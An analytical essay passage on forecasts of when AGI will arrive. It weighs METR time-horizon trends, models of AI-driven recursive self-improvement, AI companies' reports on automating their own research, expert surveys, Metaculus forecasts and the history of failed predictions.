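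In January 2026, press reports said that Kokotajlo had pushed his forecast back to 2034. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on *The Guardian*, gives two dates that such headlines conflate. Kokotajlo and his co-authors had moved their forecast for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s. The 2034 date was for superintelligence, which the scenario had placed in early 2028, and not for AGI in the sense of matching people at most cognitive work.

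The change was also smaller than a comparison with 2027 would suggest. Kokotajlo wrote on X that the team's timelines were already longer than 2027 when it published the scenario and were now a bit longer still. The year 2027 was the most likely, but the most likely year can differ from the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is 50 percent likely to have happened. For example, someone who gives 2026 a 5 percent chance, 2027 20 percent, 2028 15 percent and 2029 12 percent has 2027 as the most likely year and 2029 as the median.

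The forecasts have since moved earlier again. METR reported in November 2026 that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributes most of the speedup to AI's help with research, but Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. The AI Futures Project then shortened its timelines. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi puts the chance that a system will fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50 percent and says he disagrees with the project on this. That implies the project's median for the milestone is no later than 2027.

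The same people first forecast autonomous coding for the early 2030s and then, within about ten months, forecast the automation of all AI research, which is harder, for 2027. They had good reasons for each change. But a median that can move by several years on one year of evidence should have a very wide range around it, and readers who remember only the date miss that uncertainty.

### Two forecasts that failed in opposite directions

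*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) is a good example of how to test such a forecast. Earlier that year, Ryan Greenblatt had found the arguments for very fast progress reasonably compelling, especially on programming tasks that a computer can check. He wrote that such progress could have meant a 50 percent horizon of eight hours by August, but GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. Progress was faster than before but without the large jumps he had considered possible, so he lowered his probability of very short timelines.

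An eight-hour time horizon was 1.8 doublings from GPT-5's result. At 135 days per doubling, models would have reached it in about April 2026, but Claude Opus 4.6 had passed it by February. The comparison is rough because METR had enlarged its task suite in between. Greenblatt's review was still sound, because he had said beforehand what fast progress would look like and changed his mind when it didn't happen.

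Cotra's forecast underestimated the pace of progress. In January 2026 she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20 percent chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20 percent chance of more than about 40. After Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours and doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to check it.

These errors were modest on the chart's logarithmic scale. Going from 24 hours to 100 takes two doublings, or eight months at four months each. The trend has therefore been a fairly good guide to the length of software tasks a year ahead. That record doesn't cover forecasts of AGI, which have to extend the trend several doublings further and then assume that a certain task length is enough for AGI.

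### Reasons the trend could slow or matter less

In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and compute, Toby Ord wrote that he expected an appreciable slowdown from 2027 onwards. Much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, which companies could expand quickly because it had used so little of their compute. A company that spends 99 units of compute on pre-training and 1 on reinforcement learning can increase reinforcement learning 99-fold by nearly doubling its total, from 100 to 198. Another 99-fold increase would raise the total to 9,900, which is 50 times larger.

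If ability grows with the logarithm of the amount of reinforcement learning, as the published charts suggest, the same improvement becomes far more expensive once that stage takes up half the budget. This is a good reason not to extend the 89-day doubling time for many years, but a weaker basis for predicting when the slowdown will start. Developers may find more efficient methods, perhaps with AI's help, and METR's November findings showed no sign of slowing by late 2026.

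In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then both at Princeton University, question how much the trend matters. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products, and the slow process by which organisations adopt those products and change how they work. A longer horizon on METR's tests does not speed up this last stage. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity, because owners first had to redesign buildings and jobs around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take a similar time, particularly where mistakes are dangerous and regulators or managers want proof of reliability.

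They also think benchmarks favour work that is easy to score. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that METR's more creative tests were a welcome change, and that he wasn't surprised models fell short on them. This supports Naam's complaint about clean tasks, though models improved on OpenAI's real research work during 2026.

Their argument applies more to the effects of AGI than to when it arrives. A system could match people at nearly all cognitive tasks years before hospitals and banks let it do much. But if AGI means doing most economically valuable work in practice, slow adoption delays AGI itself. The argument is weakest inside the AI companies, where the engineers who build the agents are also their first users. By October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices.

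## Whether AGI could come soon even if language models are not enough

All of these forecasts extend trends in language models. But even if language models can never become AGI, AGI could still come soon, unless whatever they lack will take a long time to find. Past breakthroughs offer a rough way to estimate how long that might take, and language models could shorten the search by helping with the research.

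### The spacing of past breakthroughs

In May 2026, Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that AGI could be close even if it needs a new kind of system. He lists the main discoveries behind today's models: neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and chain of thought in 2024. Sceptics such as LeCun and Marcus usually think the field went wrong with transformers and language models, so he asks when to expect another discovery as important as those.

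His answer relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted T years will probably last about as long again. The rule follows if we assume that we are looking at the current method at a random point in its reign. Suppose it will reign for L years in total. The share of its reign that is already over, T/L, is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A successor arrives within t years if L is no greater than T + t, which means that T/L is at least T/(T + t). The probability of this is

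P(successor within t years) = 1 − T/(T + t) = t/(T + t)

The probability reaches 25 percent when t is a third of T, and 50 percent when t equals T.

| Discovery to be matched | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
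| Multi-layer networks | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

Alexander concludes from the two middle rows that even people who expect AGI to need a discovery of this size should give it a 25 percent chance of arriving within three to five years, which is about as long as people who think language models are enough expect AGI to take.

The result depends heavily on the starting date, and the same rule gives a 25 percent chance that the transformer's successor will take more than 27 years. Assuming that we are at a random point in the reign is also a way of expressing ignorance, and other assumptions are just as reasonable. One is that breakthroughs arrive at a constant average rate. Alexander's list contains two of the right size, deep learning and the transformer, in the 59 years since 1967. At that rate, the chance of another within three years is 1 − e^(−3 × 2/59), or 10 percent.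 If we count only the 16 years since 2010, which contain one, the chance is 17 percent. These figures are lower than Alexander's but still too high for anyone to be confident that AGI is far off.

A bigger problem is that the next great discovery may not be the one AGI needs. The sceptics themselves regard the transformer as a great discovery that was not enough for AGI. If the next one has a 50 percent chance of being enough, Alexander's 25 percent estimate falls to about 12 percent.

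He anticipates the objection that discoveries get harder to find. He answers that fields also gain researchers over time, which keeps the intervals between discoveries roughly constant, and that AI has gained researchers exceptionally fast. He also argues that a new discovery could become useful sooner than the transformer did. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but companies spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computing power to test a new method quickly. This seems right for a method that learns from existing data, but one that has to learn from physical actions might also need data that nobody has collected.

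Alexander adds that companies won't need a new method while language models keep improving with scale, and that they will quickly try alternatives if scaling stops working. But progress might not appear to slow even if language models lack lasting learning, because scores could keep rising on tests that don't measure it. Companies would then have little reason to switch.

### When research speeds itself up

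Lindy's law assumes that research continues at its usual pace. If AI doubled that pace, three years would bring six years' worth of research, and the chance of finding a successor to the transformer in that time would rise from 25 to 40 percent. The research-tool claim requires only that AI speed up research in this way.

A stronger version of the argument is that faster progress could produce better AI, which would speed up progress further. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) also considers milder outcomes, in which AI only multiplies the speed of progress or the gains soon fade.

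Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out what separates these outcomes. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay the same. More efficient algorithms make models more capable, more capable models do more research, and more research makes the algorithms more efficient. Progress accelerates by itself if a 1 percent gain in efficiency eventually leads to a further gain of more than 1 percent. In a simplified notation, the condition is

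r × u × c > 1

Here r is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The term u is the proportional increase in research effort from a model that scores one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and c is how strongly that score responds to algorithmic efficiency.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r at 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They put c at 6.5, which means a 1 percent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. The condition then requires u to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching models had made its research at least 15 percent more productive.

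The only available estimate of u is crude. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough, though it is getting stronger.

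Better data could easily change that verdict. Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate in which efficiency grows tenfold each year. If research inputs still triple, r becomes ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.1, and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, which a 9 percent gain would exceed. But if the staff had become only twice as productive, the gain per point would be 4 percent, which is below the threshold under either estimate. The average also doesn't show recent changes. If productivity doubled over the last four points, for example, each of those points brought a 19 percent gain. In a METR (2026) note, two of the economists call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

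### If AI did all the research

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers what would happen after AI research and development is fully automated. Its more than 20 co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They think AI is on track to do most of this work within a few years, and possibly all of it. By extending METR's recent time-horizon trend, they tentatively estimate that AI will be able to automate months-long projects in mid-2028.

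Full automation would greatly enlarge the research workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens to do what takes a person up to a working day. At that rate, OpenAI's daily tokens would do the work of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction and assume that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's.

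If research effort then grew in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, u × c would equal 1 and the condition would simply be r > 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI. Averaging the underlying figures, they calculate that each doubling of efficiency would take 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take

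4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

Progress would by then be more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth would take about five weeks.

The estimates of r are too uncertain to support much confidence in this result. For two of the three areas, the 90 percent interval includes values below 1, at which progress would fade. The data also come from years in which computing power grew rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to better algorithms in these estimates may have come from more chips. Chan and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They agree that AI's contribution hasn't yet reached the threshold, but they think newer systems are probably approaching it.

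### What the companies report

Most evidence about the current speed-up comes from AI companies, which often rate themselves. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had achieved its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports this as systems "routinely" completing such tasks. "Routinely" seems too strong, since OpenAI's own figures show that in October its agents still failed at most research tasks lasting four to eight hours. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks of that length still needed human intervention. People also still set the company's research priorities.

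Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development that Claude completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August, as rated by the company's own models. Even if the ratings are right, they don't measure how much faster the work gets done. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, projects would finish 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. Claude also helps with the rest, so the true speed-up could be higher, but Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. METR later estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration, which may partly reflect higher spending.

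The amount of code has grown much more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output, assuming a line of code is worth as much as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. Agents may write longer code than people would, and the extra code needs checking. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

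Staff surveys are a poor substitute for measuring results. According to METR, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees when it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace its entry-level researchers. METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and noted that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Employees may overestimate how much time a model saves them, or overlook what it could do with better tools.

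Outside assessments are more cautious. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026), judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), judged OpenAI's results on real research tasks to be flat. That is hard to reconcile with how much the agents' success rates had risen by October. But success on separate tasks need not speed up research as a whole, and none of these figures measures the search for a new kind of system.

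### Compute and experiments

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, a 2026 interview study of 25 researchers, found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies. Company researchers have seen newer systems, but they also chose employers that expect this kind of progress, so the split is weak evidence for either side. The bottlenecks that sceptics name are easier to assess than this difference of opinion.

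One limit on automated research is the computing power needed for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10 percent of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If a million automated researchers shared the chips that a thousand people use now, each would have a thousandth of the computing power that each person has today. They could choose their experiments more carefully, but many would have to wait for results.

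Forethought, a research organisation, replies that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same chips could support more of them. This doesn't solve the problem if experiments have to grow with the models they are meant to improve, because a tenfold gain in efficiency would allow a model effectively ten times as large, but testing ideas for it would also take ten times as much work. Chan and colleagues say that, based on the limited data available, a software-driven explosion would then be impossible. Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow this way, because researchers can sometimes predict the behaviour of large models from small ones.

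Training time is another limit, since a frontier run can take three months or more. If each generation of AI halved the time needed to build the next, starting at 12 months, the generations would take 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and infinitely many would fit into two years. But if no generation can take less than three months, progress settles at four generations a year. Ord shows that growth can't head towards infinity at a finite date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Four generations a year could still bring AGI soon, so this limit counts against the most extreme forecasts much more than against short timelines.

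AI may also speed up only part of the work. If a training process has two steps that cost the same and AI makes one free, the total cost falls by half, and more progress on that step can't lower it further. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts" that end when the remaining step becomes the bottleneck. Companies could relieve some bottlenecks by spending their growing revenue on more chips, a loop that *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* includes in its condition for explosive growth. But building data centres takes much longer than changing software.

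### Judgement

Judgement is the most relevant bottleneck for the claim that language models could serve as research tools, because finding what they lack is an open-ended problem. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each paper, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credits for experiments, and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' versions as conference reviewers and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

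The two agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions much like those of the original researchers. They rejected these ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unused. Automated reviews repeatedly identified weaknesses that human reviewers later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

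Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and found nearly all the same failures. Both models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so the study can't show what the best systems could do by the end of 2026. The study is still better evidence about open-ended research than the amount of code a company merges.

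Other results are more favourable. In cases that Anthropic assessed, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. Choosing a good next step in an existing project is easier than deciding when to abandon it, but it is part of the same skill. One of three papers from another automated system passed peer review at a 2025 conference workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference.

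Agents also have trouble improving on work that experts have already refined. The Decoder describes a METR test based on a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had cut the training time by a factor of 33 through 82 improvements, though two leading contributors said they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. METR gave six models a budget of up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimised version, and they made only small contributions. The company Prime Intellect reports that its agents beat a human baseline on a similar task, so the result may depend on the agents and the starting point.

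If the missing ability is lasting learning, AI agents may be able to search for it by trial and error, because a program can measure how much a system improves with experience. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI trying to raise benchmark scores might discover algorithms that learn from few examples and update their weights while in use. But someone would first have to design a benchmark that rewards this kind of learning and is hard to cheat. Models did badly at designing evaluations in METR's November tests.

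## Expert surveys, forecasting platforms and the record of past predictions

How soon AI could greatly speed up its own research depends on quantities that nobody has measured well, and informed people estimate them very differently. Surveys and forecasting platforms combine many opinions, so their results depend less on any one person's temperament or employer. Even so, their central dates for AGI run from 2027 to 2098, and much of that range comes from differences in the questions they asked.

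### Surveys of AI researchers

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report by a panel of 24 experienced researchers (AIhub, *Report on the future of AI research*, 2025). AAAI also surveyed its wider community for the report and received 475 replies (AAAI, 2025). About two-thirds of the respondents worked mainly in academia and 19 percent in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76 percent of respondents said that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

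The question included no date, so the result is not a forecast that AGI is far off. A researcher can think that scaling will fail and still expect AGI by 2030. The result is only weak evidence against the sufficiency claim, because respondents had to decide for themselves whether "current approaches" included reasoning training, tools and agents.

Some researchers think that AGI is already here or close, and also that it needs a fundamental breakthrough. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3 percent thought AGI already existed, 24.3 percent expected it within two years,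 and 19.4 percent expected it in three to five. Yet 52.4 percent thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough. If everyone answered both questions, at least 19 people thought both that AGI was here or at most five years away and that it needed a breakthrough. With so few respondents, each percentage could be off by about ten points even in a random sample, and people who answer an online poll may not be representative of AI researchers.

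AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers from leading AI conferences and journals four times. Respondents estimate when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people ("high-level machine intelligence") and when machines will be able to take over every occupation. The table shows when the combined answers reach a 50 percent probability. The numbers of respondents come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the dates from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 round.

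| Survey round | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 (2060 in the 2023 paper) | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts published the latest round of its survey in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, so they don't reflect later progress. It sent 19,874 invitations, and about 10 percent of recipients replied. Staff of frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts used to compile its list of invitees.

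AI researchers expect high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, in 2042, but they don't expect full automation of occupations until 2098. Occupations are made up of tasks, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence, and the organisers say it isn't clear why researchers put it 56 years later. The gap has narrowed from more than a century in 2022, but it is still about three times as large as the total shift in the "every task" date since 2016. A writer could therefore quote either 2042 or 2098 as the opinion of AI researchers.

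Turning the answers into one date also takes judgement. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts must then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. Suppose three people put the chance of AGI by 2042 at 90, 40 and 20 percent. The mean is 50 percent, which makes 2042 the headline date, but using the median of 40 percent would give a later date.

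### A panel and a forecasting platform

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites evidence that their accuracy in forecasting world politics lasts for years.

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year they expected this if it happened. To meet the institute's 90th-percentile standard for AGI, a system must be commercially available, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and beat professionals on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation. A footnote in the institute's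 *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) words the last requirement differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of such agreement before 2100. If it happened, experts put the chance at 25 percent by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047. News reports that call 2050 the experts' median date for AGI leave out the condition. Multiplying by 0.8 gives the overall chances:

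- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

The overall chance of AGI reaches 50 percent in about 2057. The date is approximate because medians of separate answers don't combine exactly. Experts therefore saw AGI by the late 2030s as a real possibility, but gave it a chance well below 50 percent.

Panelists were also forecasting when there would be agreement that the system existed, which could come years after the system itself. In an earlier round, the institute had asked what share of the panel would choose each of several scenarios as the best description of AI progress by 2030, and reported the answers as probabilities. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, the critic of *AI 2027*, shows why this was a mistake. Someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid,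 and so answer 20 percent for an outcome they consider impossible. The institute corrected its report, as the comments on its *Introducing LEAP* acknowledge, and the 2026 question does ask for a probability.

Metaculus lets anyone forecast, and about 1,800 people have estimated when a "weakly general" AI will pass the four tests in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). The median forecast was 19 April 2027 in August 2025, 23 June 2028 by mid-2026, and 3 September 2027 later that year. A second Metaculus question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), also requires the AI to assemble a model car. Its median was July 2032 in August 2025 and later moved to 8 November 2030.

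The median of a forecast can move later simply because time passes without the event happening. In August 2025 forecasters gave a 25 percent chance that weakly general AI would arrive by 9 January 2026. When it did not, the new median became the midpoint of the remaining 75 percent, which was the 62.5 percent mark of the original forecast. If the probability rose steadily between the old median and the old 75 percent mark in June 2030, the new median would fall around November 2028. The actual median in mid-2026 was about five months earlier than that, so the news in between had, if anything, shortened forecasters' timelines.

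| Forecast | Answers from | What has to happen | Median | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general | Second half of 2026 | One system passes four tests | 2027 | 1 |
| Metaculus, first general | Second half of 2026 | Exams, programming, a Turing test and a model car | 2030 | 4 |
| AI Impacts, tasks | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 | 18 |
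| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 | 21 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 | 24 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | December 2024 | Machines can take over every occupation | 2098 | 74 |

Passing a few tests is easier than outdoing professionals in every office job, which explains part of the gap between 2027 and 2050. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that a system could meet Metaculus's definition of general AI and still be unable to do most remote jobs, because the definition does not cover long independent work or new scientific insight. But definitions can't explain all the differences between the dates. AI Impacts' "every task" includes physical work, so it should be harder to achieve than the institute's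 standard, yet AI Impacts' date is earlier.

Forecasts also depend on who makes them. According to 80,000 Hours, Metaculus seems to attract people who are unusually interested in AI, who may expect AGI sooner. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises a similar concern about surveys of AI researchers, who may be more optimistic about their field than other people are.

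### Sixty years of missed dates

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Both were wrong by decades, although few people knew more about the subject.

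Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala later collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction, and experts' predictions were similar to non-experts'. That range suits forecasters because it makes the subject urgent, but nobody can check the prediction for years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cautions that the dataset is limited.

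This pattern fits the moderate forecasts better than the short ones, though sceptics can use it against short timelines. AI Impacts' date of 2042 and both of the institute's medians lie 15 to 25 years ahead, while the Metaculus dates are much closer. Even for the moderate forecasts, the pattern doesn't prove that people are saying "twenty years" out of habit. If they were, the distance to AI Impacts' date would have stayed constant, but it fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024.

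In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported a poll, which they had first described in 2014, whose respondents gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050. AI Impacts' 2024 result falls in the same period, so the expected date has not moved later, though the forecast has not yet come true.

### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. In July 2025 AI achieved a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and specialists in the subject 8.6 percent. The result favours the specialists, who gave it 3.7 times the probability, but both groups had thought it very unlikely. Because the tournament had 172 questions,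 one event with a 2.3 percent forecast does not show that the superforecasters forecast badly.

More recent forecasts also underestimated the pace of progress. In its spring 2026 survey, the institute asked experts to predict the longest 80 percent time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. That implies a doubling every seven months, close to the average since 2019, although horizons had recently been doubling about every four months. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours, less than the four hours that Naam gives.

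Experts expected an 80 percent horizon of eight hours by 2030, and superforecasters expected it by 2028. Starting from Mythos Preview's result, even a doubling time of 196 days would produce an eight-hour horizon by early 2027. An earlier Forecasting Research Institute post, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, concluded that the median expert seemed to be substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks.

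These errors are a good reason to move the experts' dates earlier, but by proportionally less than the errors themselves. Experts can underestimate benchmark scores and still be right that much of the work remains after systems score highly, as the gap in performance between METR's clean tasks and its open-ended ones suggests.

Superforecasters now expect AGI sooner than they did in 2022. That year, before ChatGPT's release, 33 superforecasters gave a median 25 percent chance of AGI by 2048 under Metaculus's definition, according to 80,000 Hours. Superforecasters' 2026 answers imply about a 40 percent chance by 2047, under a definition that is harder to meet in most respects.

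AI Impacts' "every task" date has also moved earlier in each new round. Forecasters who can tell which way they will revise next should make the revision now, so repeated moves in one direction suggest that people react too slowly. Three moves are weak evidence, since three random moves would all go in the same direction one time in four. Zvi likewise writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many of the updates from forecasters who shortened their timelines in late 2026 look like corrections they should have made months earlier.

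### What a record without a success can teach

Nobody can check whether a forecaster is well calibrated about the arrival of AGI, because it will happen at most once. The lack of AGI so far rules out only dates that have passed. Whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2080, every prediction of an earlier date will have failed.

A simple rule shows how little the calendar says. Assume that every year since 1956, when AI research got its name, had the same unknown chance of producing AGI, and that at the start every value of that chance was equally plausible. After n years without AGI, the chance that it arrives within the next t years is

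t / (n + 1 + t)

After 70 years, this rule gives a 1.4 percent chance for the next year and 12 percent for the next ten. In 1965 it would have given Simon's twenty-year forecast a 67 percent chance, so his error was more in his certainty than in his optimism. The rule also gives the same answer whether today's best program plays draughts or solves research problems in mathematics. It is a reasonable starting point, which forecasters then need to adjust using evidence about current systems.

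We can learn more about forecasters from the failed predictions. Simon and Minsky understood the machines of their day, but they had no successful forecasts of human-level AI to learn from. Researchers find out within days or weeks whether an experiment has worked, but they get no useful feedback on a prediction about 2050 for most of their careers. Superforecasters do get feedback, mainly on questions that resolve within months or a few years. Their skill may not carry over to a new technology. They forecast AI's performance at the Mathematical Olympiad less accurately than the specialists did, though their forecasts for METR's eight-hour milestone look less wrong than the experts'.

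Forecasting skill is also hard to measure in absolute terms. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) points out that a perfect record doesn't show skill if the questions were as easy as whether the sun will rise, so skill can only be judged by comparing forecasters with each other. Metaculus's professional forecasters do better in such comparisons than its community as a whole, but its AGI dates come from the community.

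Adding more people helps only if their errors differ. If σ is one person's typical error and ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors, the average of n forecasts has a typical error of

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the correlation between forecasters' errors is 0.5, averaging ten people's forecasts reduces the error by 26 percent, and averaging 1,580 people's reduces it by 29 percent. AI researchers read the same papers and use the same products, so surveying a large number of them may do little to guard against a shared mistake.

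This also affects how much weight the newest forecasts deserve. METR's report of 5 November 2026 on Anthropic's faster progress led several prominent forecasters to shorten their timelines within weeks. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as saying the intelligence explosion now seems set for 2027 "after all". The article describes the people involved as a small world in which many know each other, and calls their premises hotly contested.

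They were largely responding to the same report, so their agreement is closer to one new piece of evidence than to several. The evidence is hard to judge because, although four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, the company redacted the most important data, which it called proprietary. Even Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.
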